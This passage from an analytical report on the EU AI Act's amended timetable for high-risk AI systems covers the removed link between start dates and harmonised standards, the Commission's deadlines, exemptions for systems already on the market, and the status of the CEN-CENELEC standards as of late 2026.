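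This split lets the Commission cite standards and governments approve notified bodies before any company has to comply. The duties on companies in Section 5, such as monitoring high-risk systems after sale, have little effect until the classification test in Section 1 applies.

Article 6(5), on the classification guidelines, is in Section 1, but it puts a duty on the Commission, not on companies. Parliament and Council give no reason for the exception in the recitals. They probably made it because the guidelines are most useful before the rules start. Without it, the Commission would have had no duty to explain which systems are high-risk until the rules already applied to companies.

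The exception leaves in place a mismatch of dates from the original AI Act. Article 6(5) sets a deadline of 2 February 2026, but it has no start date of its own, so it has applied only since 2 August 2026, six months after that deadline.

### What remains of the link

Parliament and Council removed the legal effect of the link to standards but kept the Commission's reasons for it. In recital 40 (recital 22 in the proposal), they still give late standards as a reason for the delay, call timely support "important" and write that the Commission "should ensure" that support is in place "in due time".

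In a note to national officials, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), the Council's presidency had explained that its addition to this wording was meant to "re-emphasise the importance" of having support tools on time. It did not present the addition as a condition.

A recital could not have made the start date conditional. It can help a court interpret an unclear article, but "2 December 2027" has only one meaning. A court that added "if the standards are ready" would be rewriting the article, and would also have to invent the condition's details, such as which measures count, who judges them and how long the rules should wait.

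The drafting history supports the same reading, because Parliament and Council deliberately removed the link between the high-risk start date and the readiness of standards. Even the version with the link had backstop dates, so no version of the text contained the automatic extension that some companies might hope to find in recital 40.

Suppose an authority fines the provider of a new CV-sorting tool in February 2028 because the tool wrongly rejects too many applicants. The provider could not defend itself by showing that the accuracy standard was missing. The fine might be smaller, since authorities must consider the circumstances of a breach, but the provider would still have to fix the tool.

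Parliament and Council wrote that they wanted support measures to be ready on time partly "to avoid further delays" in applying the AI Act. They evidently expected that a lack of standards could lead to calls for another postponement.

### Deadlines for the Commission

Some of the Commission's other duties are in the articles, where they are binding. The table lists those that matter most for the high-risk rules.

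| Deadline | What the Commission must do | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Publish guidelines on combining the AI Act with product law | Makers of Annex I systems, except machinery |
| 2 August 2027 | Specify where product law allows limits on AI Act requirements | Makers of Annex I systems, except machinery |
| 2 September 2027 | Adopt guidance and a template for post-market monitoring plans | All providers of high-risk systems |
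| "Without undue delay" | Request standards that serve the AI Act and product law together | Makers of Annex I systems |
| None | Issue guidelines on the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 and on deployers' duties | Providers and deployers |

The guidelines due on 1 August 2027 should explain how, in practice, manufacturers can avoid duplicating work they already do under product law. The maker of a surgical robot, for example, already runs a risk management process and a quality management system under medical device law. Articles 9(10) and 17(3) of the AI Act let it add AI-specific risks to those systems instead of building a second set, and Article 8(2) allows much the same for testing and documentation. Recital 37 describes the guidelines as help for everyone covered by Annex I, but the article requiring them is limited to the product laws in Section A, so the Commission has no duty to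 cover machinery.

By the next day, the Commission must have adopted delegated acts specifying which AI Act requirements it will limit where a product law already protects people at least as well. These acts can affect most of the requirements for systems and many of the duties of companies, in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. Parliament or Council can veto a delegated act within three months and can extend that period by another three. If the Commission adopts an act on the last permitted day, the maker of the surgical robot might not know until 2 February 2028 which requirements it can ignore, and would then have six months left.

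A notified body (a certifier) approved under one of the Section A product laws may also assess AI in those products if its approval already covered certain requirements of the AI Act. It must apply for designation under the AI Act by 27 January 2028, 18 months after the amending regulation's entry into force. According to recital 18, its power to assess AI also ends on that date, although the article sets no end date. If the recital is followed, the power would expire six months before the rules for Annex I systems start, so it would help only manufacturers that wanted an early assessment.

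The guidance due on 2 September 2027 covers post-market monitoring, in which providers collect and review experience with a system in use so that they notice when something needs correcting. The Commission was originally supposed to impose a binding template for the monitoring plan. It told national officials in January 2026 that it had proposed non-binding guidance instead because companies had asked for flexibility. The Council's presidency then suggested a deadline to match the later start of the high-risk rules. The final date leaves providers of Annex III systems three months before those rules apply to them. That is tight because the monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, which providers have to complete before they start selling.

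In recital 21, Parliament and Council also call for further standards to help companies that must follow both the AI Act and a product law. Unlike the promise in recital 40, this call has a binding counterpart in the new paragraph in Article 40(2), under which the Commission "shall request" such documents from the standards bodies. The Commission only has to ask, and the standards bodies can refuse or deliver late. The new documents should also build on AI Act standards that the Commission has already cited in the Official Journal, so they are unlikely to be finished before that first set is done. They may come too late for many products launched in August 2028.

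If the Commission misses one of its deadlines, Parliament, the Council or a member state could in principle sue it for failing to act. A judgment would probably come after the rules had started to apply, and winning would not change the start date.

The choice of deadlines is strange, given that the law delayed the high-risk rules because ten standards were late. The Commission has no new deadline for those standards or for guidelines on the core requirements. The provider of the CV-sorting tool knows when to expect help with its monitoring plan, but not with accuracy, data quality or human oversight.

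### Systems already on the market

The start date also determines which systems the high-risk rules will ever cover. Under the amended Article 111(2), the AI Act applies to operators of high-risk systems placed on the market or put into service before "the date of application of ..." only if the systems' design changes significantly on or after that date. Chapter III has several dates of application, so the phrase must refer to the date Sections 1 to 3 start to apply to each group of systems, which is 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

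For Annex I systems, the rules start 12 months later than planned, but the exemption covers another 24 months of product launches. The original Article 111(2) set the cut-off for the exemption at 2 August 2026 for every high-risk system, even though the rules for Annex I systems started a year later. A medical device launched in October 2026 would have had to comply from August 2027. Now it is exempt unless its design changes significantly after August 2028.

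The exemption also relieves customers of duties. In the definitions that Osborne Clarke reproduces, "operator" includes deployers, importers and distributors as well as providers. An employer that uses an exempt CV-sorting tool therefore has no duty under the AI Act to tell applicants that software helps make decisions about them. The bans in Article 5 and other laws still apply to old systems.

Parliament and Council did not define a significant change in design. Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act*, a law firm's article on the original law, points out that recital 177 of the AI Act links the term to "substantial modification", which is defined as a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. That definition fits exempt systems badly, because they never had a conformity assessment under the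 AI Act. Replacing the model that ranks applicants would surely count as significant, and changing the colour of a button would not. Retraining the same model every month on new data is much harder to classify.

In recital 39, Parliament and Council kept the proposal's "type and model" reading, under which one lawful sale before the cut-off also exempts later units. This is generous, because EU product law normally applies to each unit based on when it reaches the market. BDI had wanted the reading in the articles. It probably still has effect in the recital, because "systems" in Article 111(2) can mean either single copies or a product line, and a recital can settle that kind of ambiguity.

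The recital is less clear about updates. In one sentence the exemption lasts while the design "remains unchanged", and in another only a "significant change" ends it. Under the article, only a significant change ends the exemption, so a provider should be able to fix a small bug without losing it. It is also unclear what counts as one unit of online subscription software, though the first customer's access would presumably be enough.

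Parliament and Council kept the original final deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which applies even if the design never changes. The deadline appears in a paragraph about systems already on the market, so a benefits tool first sold in 2028 would almost certainly have to comply from its first day. Some accounts get this wrong, including one by the law firm Cooley, which presents the date as a new, extended deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities in general.

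### The case against the exemption

Critics renewed their objections while Parliament and Council were negotiating. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, quotes Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of Parliament, who called the exemption "a loophole". He warned that companies had an incentive to launch the riskiest systems before the deadline, since those carry the most duties. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the AI Act, said that hiring software, for example, could stay outside the law indefinitely. Bram Vranken of the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory predicted that a large share of the high-risk systems marketed before December 2027 would never have to comply.

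Caroli describes the law accurately. Vranken's prediction depends on how often providers redesign their products, which nobody has measured. A rush to market is plausible, but there is no evidence of one so far. Soares gives the wrong deadline for public authorities, 31 December 2030, perhaps confusing it with the AI Act's separate deadline for the EU's large border and migration databases.

Hogan Lovells had criticised the exemption before anyone proposed a delay. EU product laws usually set a date after which companies can no longer sell products that do not comply, even if they launched them earlier. The AI Act does this for older general-purpose AI models, whose providers must comply by 2 August 2027, but not for high-risk systems sold to private customers. The firm suggested this could give older systems an unfair advantage, though it also thought fast technical progress might push many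 of them off the market.

The main reply is in recital 177 of the AI Act. As Hogan Lovells summarises it, legislators wanted legal certainty, time for companies to adapt, and no disruption for people already using AI systems. The last reason is a good one, because a hospital or employer that bought a system lawfully may be unable to rebuild it, and switching it off suddenly could do harm.

But that reason does not justify selling more copies to new customers years later, since stopping those sales would not force anyone to switch off a system. Parliament and Council had also already given companies time to adapt by postponing the rules. They could have let existing customers keep their systems and set a final date for new sales. Instead, they confirmed in recital 39 that sales may continue.

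### Three systems under the new dates

For example, a hiring tool first sold to a private employer in October 2027 is exempt because the rules for Annex III systems start about two months later. If its provider replaces the ranking model in June 2028, that is a significant change, and the provider must meet all the requirements before selling the redesigned tool. Employers that use the new version must inform applicants. An employer that keeps the old version is probably still exempt, since its copy has not changed.

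A few months either way would change the result.

| First sale | Major redesign | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | None | Exempt with no end date |
| October 2027 | November 2027 | Exempt, because the redesign came before the cut-off |
| October 2027 | June 2028 | The redesigned tool must comply from June 2028 |
| January 2028 | Any date or none | Must comply from the first sale |

Under the Commission's proposal, the October 2027 tool might not have been exempt. If the Commission had issued its confirming decision on 1 March 2027, the rules' start date and the exemption's cut-off would both have moved to 1 September 2027, a month before the tool arrived.

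An AI medical device that needs an outside assessment under medical device law and launches in September 2028 must comply with the high-risk rules from the first sale, because it is an Annex I system reaching the market after 2 August 2028. The notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of its normal device assessment, which must be finished before launch. The manufacturer therefore needs to start well before August, using whatever standards exist by then. If it had sold the first unit in July 2028, the device would have been exempt from the high-risk rules until a significant redesign, though medical device law would still have applied.

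A separate proposal to reform medical device law could change this case. In January 2026, the European Commission told national officials that it wanted to use this reform to move medical devices from Section A of Annex I to Section B. If Parliament and Council agree, the manufacturer will mainly have to follow AI requirements in medical device law, once the Commission or legislators have added them.

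The last example is a system that a public authority has used since March 2026 to score applications for benefits. Because it was in service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules don't start to apply to it on that date. The provider and the authority must both comply by 2 August 2030, or earlier if the system's design changes significantly. For example, if the provider rebuilds the scoring method in March 2029, the rules apply from then.

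The amendment made little difference to this system, because the old rule also gave it until 2030. The only change is that a redesign between August 2026 and December 2027 no longer ends the exemption early. The amendment would have mattered much more if the authority had started using the system in November 2026. The original law would have required it to comply immediately, while the amended law would give it until August 2030. Someone wrongly refused benefits in 2029 may therefore not be protected by the high-risk rules.

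### The separate route for machinery

Machinery no longer follows the main timetable because the EU's Machinery Regulation is now in Section B of Annex I. Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to AI in machines, but the classification test in Article 6(1) still does, as do some provisions on testing and on the Act's relationship to other laws.

The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which must apply by 2 August 2028. These acts must reflect the requirements for high-risk systems in Section 2 and the duties on quality management, logs, post-market monitoring and reporting serious incidents. The list does not include the duties of deployers, so a factory that uses an AI-controlled press may have fewer duties than a hospital that uses a surgical robot.

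Until the Commission cites AI standards under the Machinery Regulation, a machine that follows the cited AI Act standards is also presumed to conform with the new machinery requirements. If the AI Act standards are late, this presumption will be unavailable too.

The factory press will have no requirements equivalent to the AI Act's until the Commission adopts delegated acts, which Parliament or Council can veto within two months, or four if either extends the period. A late delegated act would therefore delay the protection, whereas the AI Act's requirements for the surgical robot start on 2 August 2028 even if the Commission has done nothing. The explanatory page *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as "relocated" and not dropped, but that will be true only once the Commission has adopted the delegated acts.

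## Standards and guidance since July 2026, and the outlook for December 2027

The high-risk rules for Annex III systems start on 2 December 2027, whether or not the standards are ready. A year before that date, providers could rely on only one of the ten standards the Commission had requested, the one on quality management. CEN and CENELEC were apparently still working on the others.

### The first cited standard

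CEN and CENELEC adopted the quality management standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. It is meant for organisations that provide AI systems in any sector, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as part of a "broader suite of related standards".

The standard gained legal effect in October 2026, three months after it was published, although the European Parliament's research service gives October as the publication date. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and announced the citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). Until the citation, companies could follow the standard but got no presumption of conformity from it. If the high-risk rules had started on 2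 August 2026, as originally planned, no provider would have had a cited standard to rely on.

The presumption now exists, but it is unclear whether it covers the quality management duty in Article 17, because Article 40 ties it to the requirements in Section 2, which does not include Article 17. A recital to the European Commission's 2025 request for standards describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15. Parliament's research service describes it more broadly, as covering "requirements and obligations". A provider can probably rely on EN 18286 for Article 17, because an authority would struggle to dismiss a standard that the Commission had requested, reviewed and cited for that purpose. There is less doubt about technical documentation, because it is a Section 2 requirement and the Commission also wanted this standard to cover it.

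If Parliament or a member state formally objects to a cited standard, the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or remove the citation, according to a letter it sent to the European Ombudsman.

ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation and helped to write EN 18286, expects the standard to bring stronger safeguards against unsafe or unfair AI. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC also says the standard addresses risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity. But a quality management standard mainly governs a company's procedures. The provider of the CV-sorting tool can use EN 18286 to decide who tests the tool, when, and what records to keep. The provider would still have to work out for itself how many suitable candidates the tool may miss.

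### The nine remaining subjects

The table shows the state of each requested standard. The project numbers come mainly from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities. "End of 2026" in the last column is the target CEN and CENELEC set in October 2025 for the delayed standards as a whole.

| Subject | Article of the AI Act | Standard or draft | Latest known stage | Expected |
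|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | In development | End of 2026 |
| Datasets | 10 | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias | In development | End of 2026 |
| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1 | Draft issued by July 2026 | End of 2026 |
| Transparency | 13 | prEN 18229-2 | In development | End of 2026 |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 | In development | End of 2026 |
| Accuracy | 15(3) | prEN 18281, for computer vision only | In development | End of 2026 |
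| Robustness | 15(4) | None on the July list | Unclear | End of 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | 15(5) | prEN 18282 | Draft issued by July 2026 | End of 2026 |
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 | Cited on 14 October 2026 | Done |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 | In development | End of 2026 |

JTC 21, the drafting committee, has divided its trustworthiness framework into separate parts for logging, transparency and human oversight. This should help, because a dispute over human oversight no longer has to delay the part on logging.

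Accuracy and robustness are the biggest gap. The only accuracy project Portail Qualité lists is on computer vision, which is no use for a tool that reads CVs. However, it lists only 17 of the committee's 35 unfinished projects, and the rest may include a general draft on accuracy and robustness.

Most of the standards look unlikely to meet the end-of-2026 target. The Slovenian editions of two drafts, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026) on cybersecurity and *prEN 18229-1* (2026) on logging, are dated 1 July 2026. National bodies normally issue such drafts for public enquiry, so both had probably reached that stage by summer.

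EN 18286 gives a rough idea of how long the remaining steps take. Its public enquiry opened on 30 October 2025, adoption followed 255 days later, and citation took another 94 days. If the enquiries on logging and cybersecurity opened on 1 July 2026 and the work moves at the same pace, CEN and CENELEC would adopt those standards in mid-March 2027 and the Commission would cite them in mid-June. Providers of Annex III systems would then have about five and a half months with the cited versions before the December 2027 start date.

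If other standards take as long as EN 18286 did to go from the opening of enquiry to citation (349 days), any whose enquiry opens after 18 December 2026 would be cited only after the rules start on 2 December 2027. This estimate is weak because it rests on one standard. CEN and CENELEC can save time by skipping the formal vote on six of the most delayed drafts, but the Commission may have to review several standards at once in 2027. The most likely outcome for December 2027 is an incomplete set of standards, with some cited only a few months earlier.

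In October, the Commission also proposed making European standard-setting faster in general and giving smaller companies more say in it (EUbusiness, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026). Any changes to the underlying regulation need approval from Parliament and the Council, so they will probably come too late for the first AI Act standards.

### Guidelines and common specifications

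The European Commission has finished its guidelines on banned practices and on what counts as an AI system, according to its overview of the AI Act. Companies can use the guidelines on what counts as an AI system to check whether their software falls outside the law, but neither set covers how to meet the high-risk requirements.

The Commission's guidelines on high-risk classification were due by 2 February 2026. The Commission missed that date and then a second one, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU Commission Delays Critical AI Act High-Risk System Guidance for Second Time* (2026). It published a draft on 19 May, but it is unclear whether it has since adopted a final version.

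The draft does settle some questions for software companies. According to a summary on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, classification depends mainly on the purpose the provider intends. The provider must assess that purpose before the system goes on sale, and a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it. Human oversight does not exempt a system, because the rules themselves require it, so the provider of the CV-sorting tool is not exempt just because a recruiter makes the final choice.

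The Commission would also assess connected systems as a whole if their joint output materially influences a decision about someone. For example, a company that sells one program to extract skills from CVs and another to score them could not call each a minor aid if together they affect who gets an interview. This would close a loophole, and it matters for AI agents, which often combine several tools.

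The guidelines on the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 would help the provider of the CV-sorting tool more, but they have no deadline. They must take account of the standards, so the Commission has a reason to wait for JTC 21.

There is no public sign that the Commission is preparing common specifications in place of the missing standards. Under Article 41, it would first have to tell a committee of national officials that it considers the legal conditions met and consult the AI Act's Advisory Forum, a body of companies, civil society groups and other interested parties. The forum elected its co-chairs and adopted its rules of procedure only on 16 November 2026, at its second meeting, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

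Common specifications require that no citation is likely "within a reasonable period", which has also become harder to show for logging and cybersecurity because drafts are in circulation. The case for common specifications on accuracy and robustness would be stronger if JTC 21 has no general draft close to completion. But common specifications also take time, and if the Commission waited until autumn 2027 to be sure they were needed, it could not have them ready by December.

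### National authorities and notified bodies

Since 2 August 2026, national authorities have been supposed to enforce every part of the AI Act that already applies, including the bans. A country without a working authority is therefore failing to enforce current law, whatever happens with the high-risk rules.

Some of this work has run late. FoxxeLabs reported that the Irish government planned to set up an AI Office of Ireland, its central coordinating authority, by 1 August 2026, a year after the deadline for naming authorities. Coordination between governments is further along, though it does not provide national authorities with inspectors or engineers. The AI Board, in which member states discuss how to apply the law, met for the tenth time on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026).

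To become a notified body, a certifier has to apply to the authority in its own country, which checks its competence and then notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the certifier is accredited and two months if it relies on other evidence. The certifier can take on customers under the AI Act only after that period.

The amending regulation shortens part of this route by letting a certifier make a single application and go through one assessment for both the AI Act and product law. Philip Haynes, a professor of public policy, explains the change in *EU AI Act implementation*, an article for the ALFIE research project. The change should help certifiers that already assess medical devices, but it does not add to their number. JTC 21 has also yet to finish the standard on conformity assessment.

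The maker of the surgical robot has until August 2028 to comply. Some providers of biometric systems need a notified body by December 2027, and the lack of standards will lead more of them to use one.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Standards that arrive in time may still lack public trust. On 16 July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about how the AI Act standards were being made. The Ombudsman investigates maladministration by EU institutions, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, so the inquiry concerned the Commission's supervision of them.

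The complaint relied on two rulings of the Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in access to them. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the drafting of standards should be as open as other EU lawmaking, and argued that a few large companies dominated the drafting. It wanted the Commission to publish who employs the experts and make consultants disclose their clients. It also wanted public minutes and working documents, and a better balance of interests on the committee.

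The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened the inquiry on 26 September 2025, and her staff inspected Commission documents. The Commission replied in February 2026 that it monitors the process and checks the result, but that the standards bodies are responsible for the technical content. Seven of its officials were registered as non-voting observers on JTC 21. In February 2025, about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts that existed at the time. The Commission had also decided to assess the finished AI standards with its own staff rather than outside consultants.

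The Commission's position on the experts' employers was weaker. When Corporate Europe Observatory requested the information under EU access rules, the Commission said it had no documents showing the experts' affiliations and did not receive the agendas and minutes directly. That may be true, but it is odd for an institution with seven observers on the committee. It also means the Commission could not easily check from its own files whether the membership was balanced.

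Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026, finding no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2025). Two days later, she announced that she had nevertheless asked the Commission, in a non-binding request, to ensure more transparency from the organisations that develop the standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

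The two results are compatible, because the Commission can follow the existing rules on standardisation even though those rules give the public little information about who wrote a text with legal effect. Naming the experts' employers would take little effort and should not slow the drafting. Publishing working documents is harder, because standards bodies earn money by selling their texts. For example, readers have to buy the cybersecurity draft in iTeh's catalogue.

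### The abandoned rule on the facts of December 2026

Parliament and Council rejected the rule analysed below, so its dates have no legal force. If the Commission's proposal had become law unchanged on 27 July 2026, with its countdowns of 6 and 12 months and its backstop dates, the high-risk start date would have depended on what the Commission accepted as adequate.

| What counts as adequate | Earliest decision | Annex III systems | Annex I systems |
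|---|---|---|---|
| All ten standards cited | Mid-June 2027 | 2 December 2027 | Mid-June 2028 |
| All ten standards published | Mid-March 2027 | Mid-September 2027 | Mid-March 2028 |
| Guidelines are enough | 5 December 2026 or before | 5 June 2027 or before | 5 December 2027 or before |

The first two rows apply the pace of EN 18286 and assume that every other draft keeps up with the drafts on logging and cybersecurity. This assumption is optimistic, so the rows show the earliest plausible dates.

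On the strict reading, which requires all ten standards to be cited, the Commission could not have issued a confirming decision by now and would probably have missed the 2 June 2027 deadline for bringing forward the Annex III start. The CV-sorting tool would then have faced the rules on 2 December 2027, the same date as under the adopted law. If every standard had arrived on schedule, the surgical robot might have faced the rules about seven weeks earlier than it now will.

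On the loose reading, the Commission could have decided already, based on one cited standard and its classification guidelines, though it might have had to finalise the guidelines first. A decision on 5 December 2026 would have started the rules for Annex III systems six months before their fixed date and the rules for Annex I systems eight months before theirs.

It is hard to imagine the Commission making an early decision, because it had justified the delay by pointing to missing standards, and nine of the ten subjects still lacked a cited one. Such a decision would have left the provider of the CV-sorting tool with six months' notice and no standard on accuracy. Replacing the link with a fixed date has therefore probably not changed the start date for Annex III systems.

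### Selling a system without standards

Harmonised standards are voluntary, so a provider can lawfully sell a high-risk system in December 2027 without them. For most Annex III systems, including the CV-sorting tool, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, but without harmonised standards it has to do more work to show that the system complies.

Without harmonised standards, a provider has more to document. Under Annex IV of the AI Act, in the amended text reproduced by Osborne Clarke, a provider that has applied none must describe in detail how it met each requirement and list any other standards and specifications it used. Its quality management system must cover both, so a company following EN 18286 still needs its own method for whatever the missing standards would have covered.

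The provider of the CV-sorting tool would have to justify its own accuracy measure, limit and test data, and compare the results for different groups. Haynes notes that the amended law allows companies to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems, if this is strictly necessary and they restrict access and delete the data afterwards. The provider could, for example, use data on applicants' ethnic origins to check whether its tool treats them equally.

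The provider can buy the European drafts and use international standards. Portail Qualité lists published international standards on data quality, unwanted bias and the robustness of neural networks. None of these documents gives a presumption of conformity, but they are still evidence of compliance. Article 8 requires providers to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", and a mature draft from JTC 21 is a good indication of what that is. An authority will therefore also ask for an explanation if the provider's tool falls well below a published draft.

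If an authority investigates, the provider still bears the burden of proof and may have to defend its choices again in another country. Providers that breach their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is lower.

A regulatory sandbox, which every member state must have by 2 August 2027, could reduce this risk. A company that tests its system there receives a report on the results, which authorities must take positively into account. If the company follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, authorities cannot fine it for breaches of the AI Act during the test. But the rules start only four months after the sandbox deadline, and a new sandbox will not have room for every provider.

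Biometric systems are the exception to self-assessment. Under Article 43, their providers may skip assessment by a notified body, an outside certifier, only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications in full. If the standards do not exist, the provider must use a notified body. Missing standards could therefore make these systems more expensive and also keep them off the market, since a company whose facial recognition software meets every requirement could still be unable to sell it if it cannot find a notified body in time.

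### Whether the delay only bought time

Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes to the AI Act "more cosmetic than real" and concludes that "Brussels only bought (itself) more time". Raposo argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and that Parliament and the Council should have reconsidered them instead of postponing them.

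She is right that most of the requirements stayed the same. A provider that finds the duty on accuracy too vague or too expensive will still find it so in December 2027, unless a standard is available by then. But she goes too far in calling the changes "cosmetic". Parliament and Council moved machinery to a separate route, and the later start lets more existing systems stay outside the high-risk rules until someone redesigns them, which is a real change for a rejected job applicant.

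Some civil society organisations object to the delay for the opposite reason. Haynes reports that they saw the amendment as a retreat from hard-won consumer and human rights. Having lost the argument over the dates, they have since turned to enforcement. Uuk reported on 24 November that civil society groups had urged EU leaders to back full enforcement of the AI Act.

On the other side, Haynes lists Arba Kokalari and most member states. Kokalari, who led the work in Parliament, presented the amendment as a way to cut bureaucracy and help start-ups. These states wanted practical changes to the timetable. Large technology companies had lobbied for more time. Haynes writes that the law "delivered for the business lobby" but also made needed changes to prevent abuse.

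Events since July support the case for some delay. On the original start date, the only finished standard was three weeks old and had no legal effect. But the extra time helps only if the people who were late use it to catch up. A year before the new date, most of the standards are still missing, so providers have more time to prepare but little more material to work from.

So far there is no visible campaign for a second postponement on the scale of the July 2025 business letter. If standards on accuracy or datasets are still missing next autumn, companies will have a strong reason to ask again, and they could request the 24-month delay that the German industry federation BDI wanted.

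By then it would probably be too late to postpone the start date again. The first postponement took 250 days from the Commission's proposal to its entry into force. At that pace, the Commission would have to propose another by 27 March 2027 for it to take effect before 2 December. Under the estimate based on EN 18286, even the standards on logging and cybersecurity would have been adopted only about two weeks before 27 March, and the Commission would not yet have cited them.
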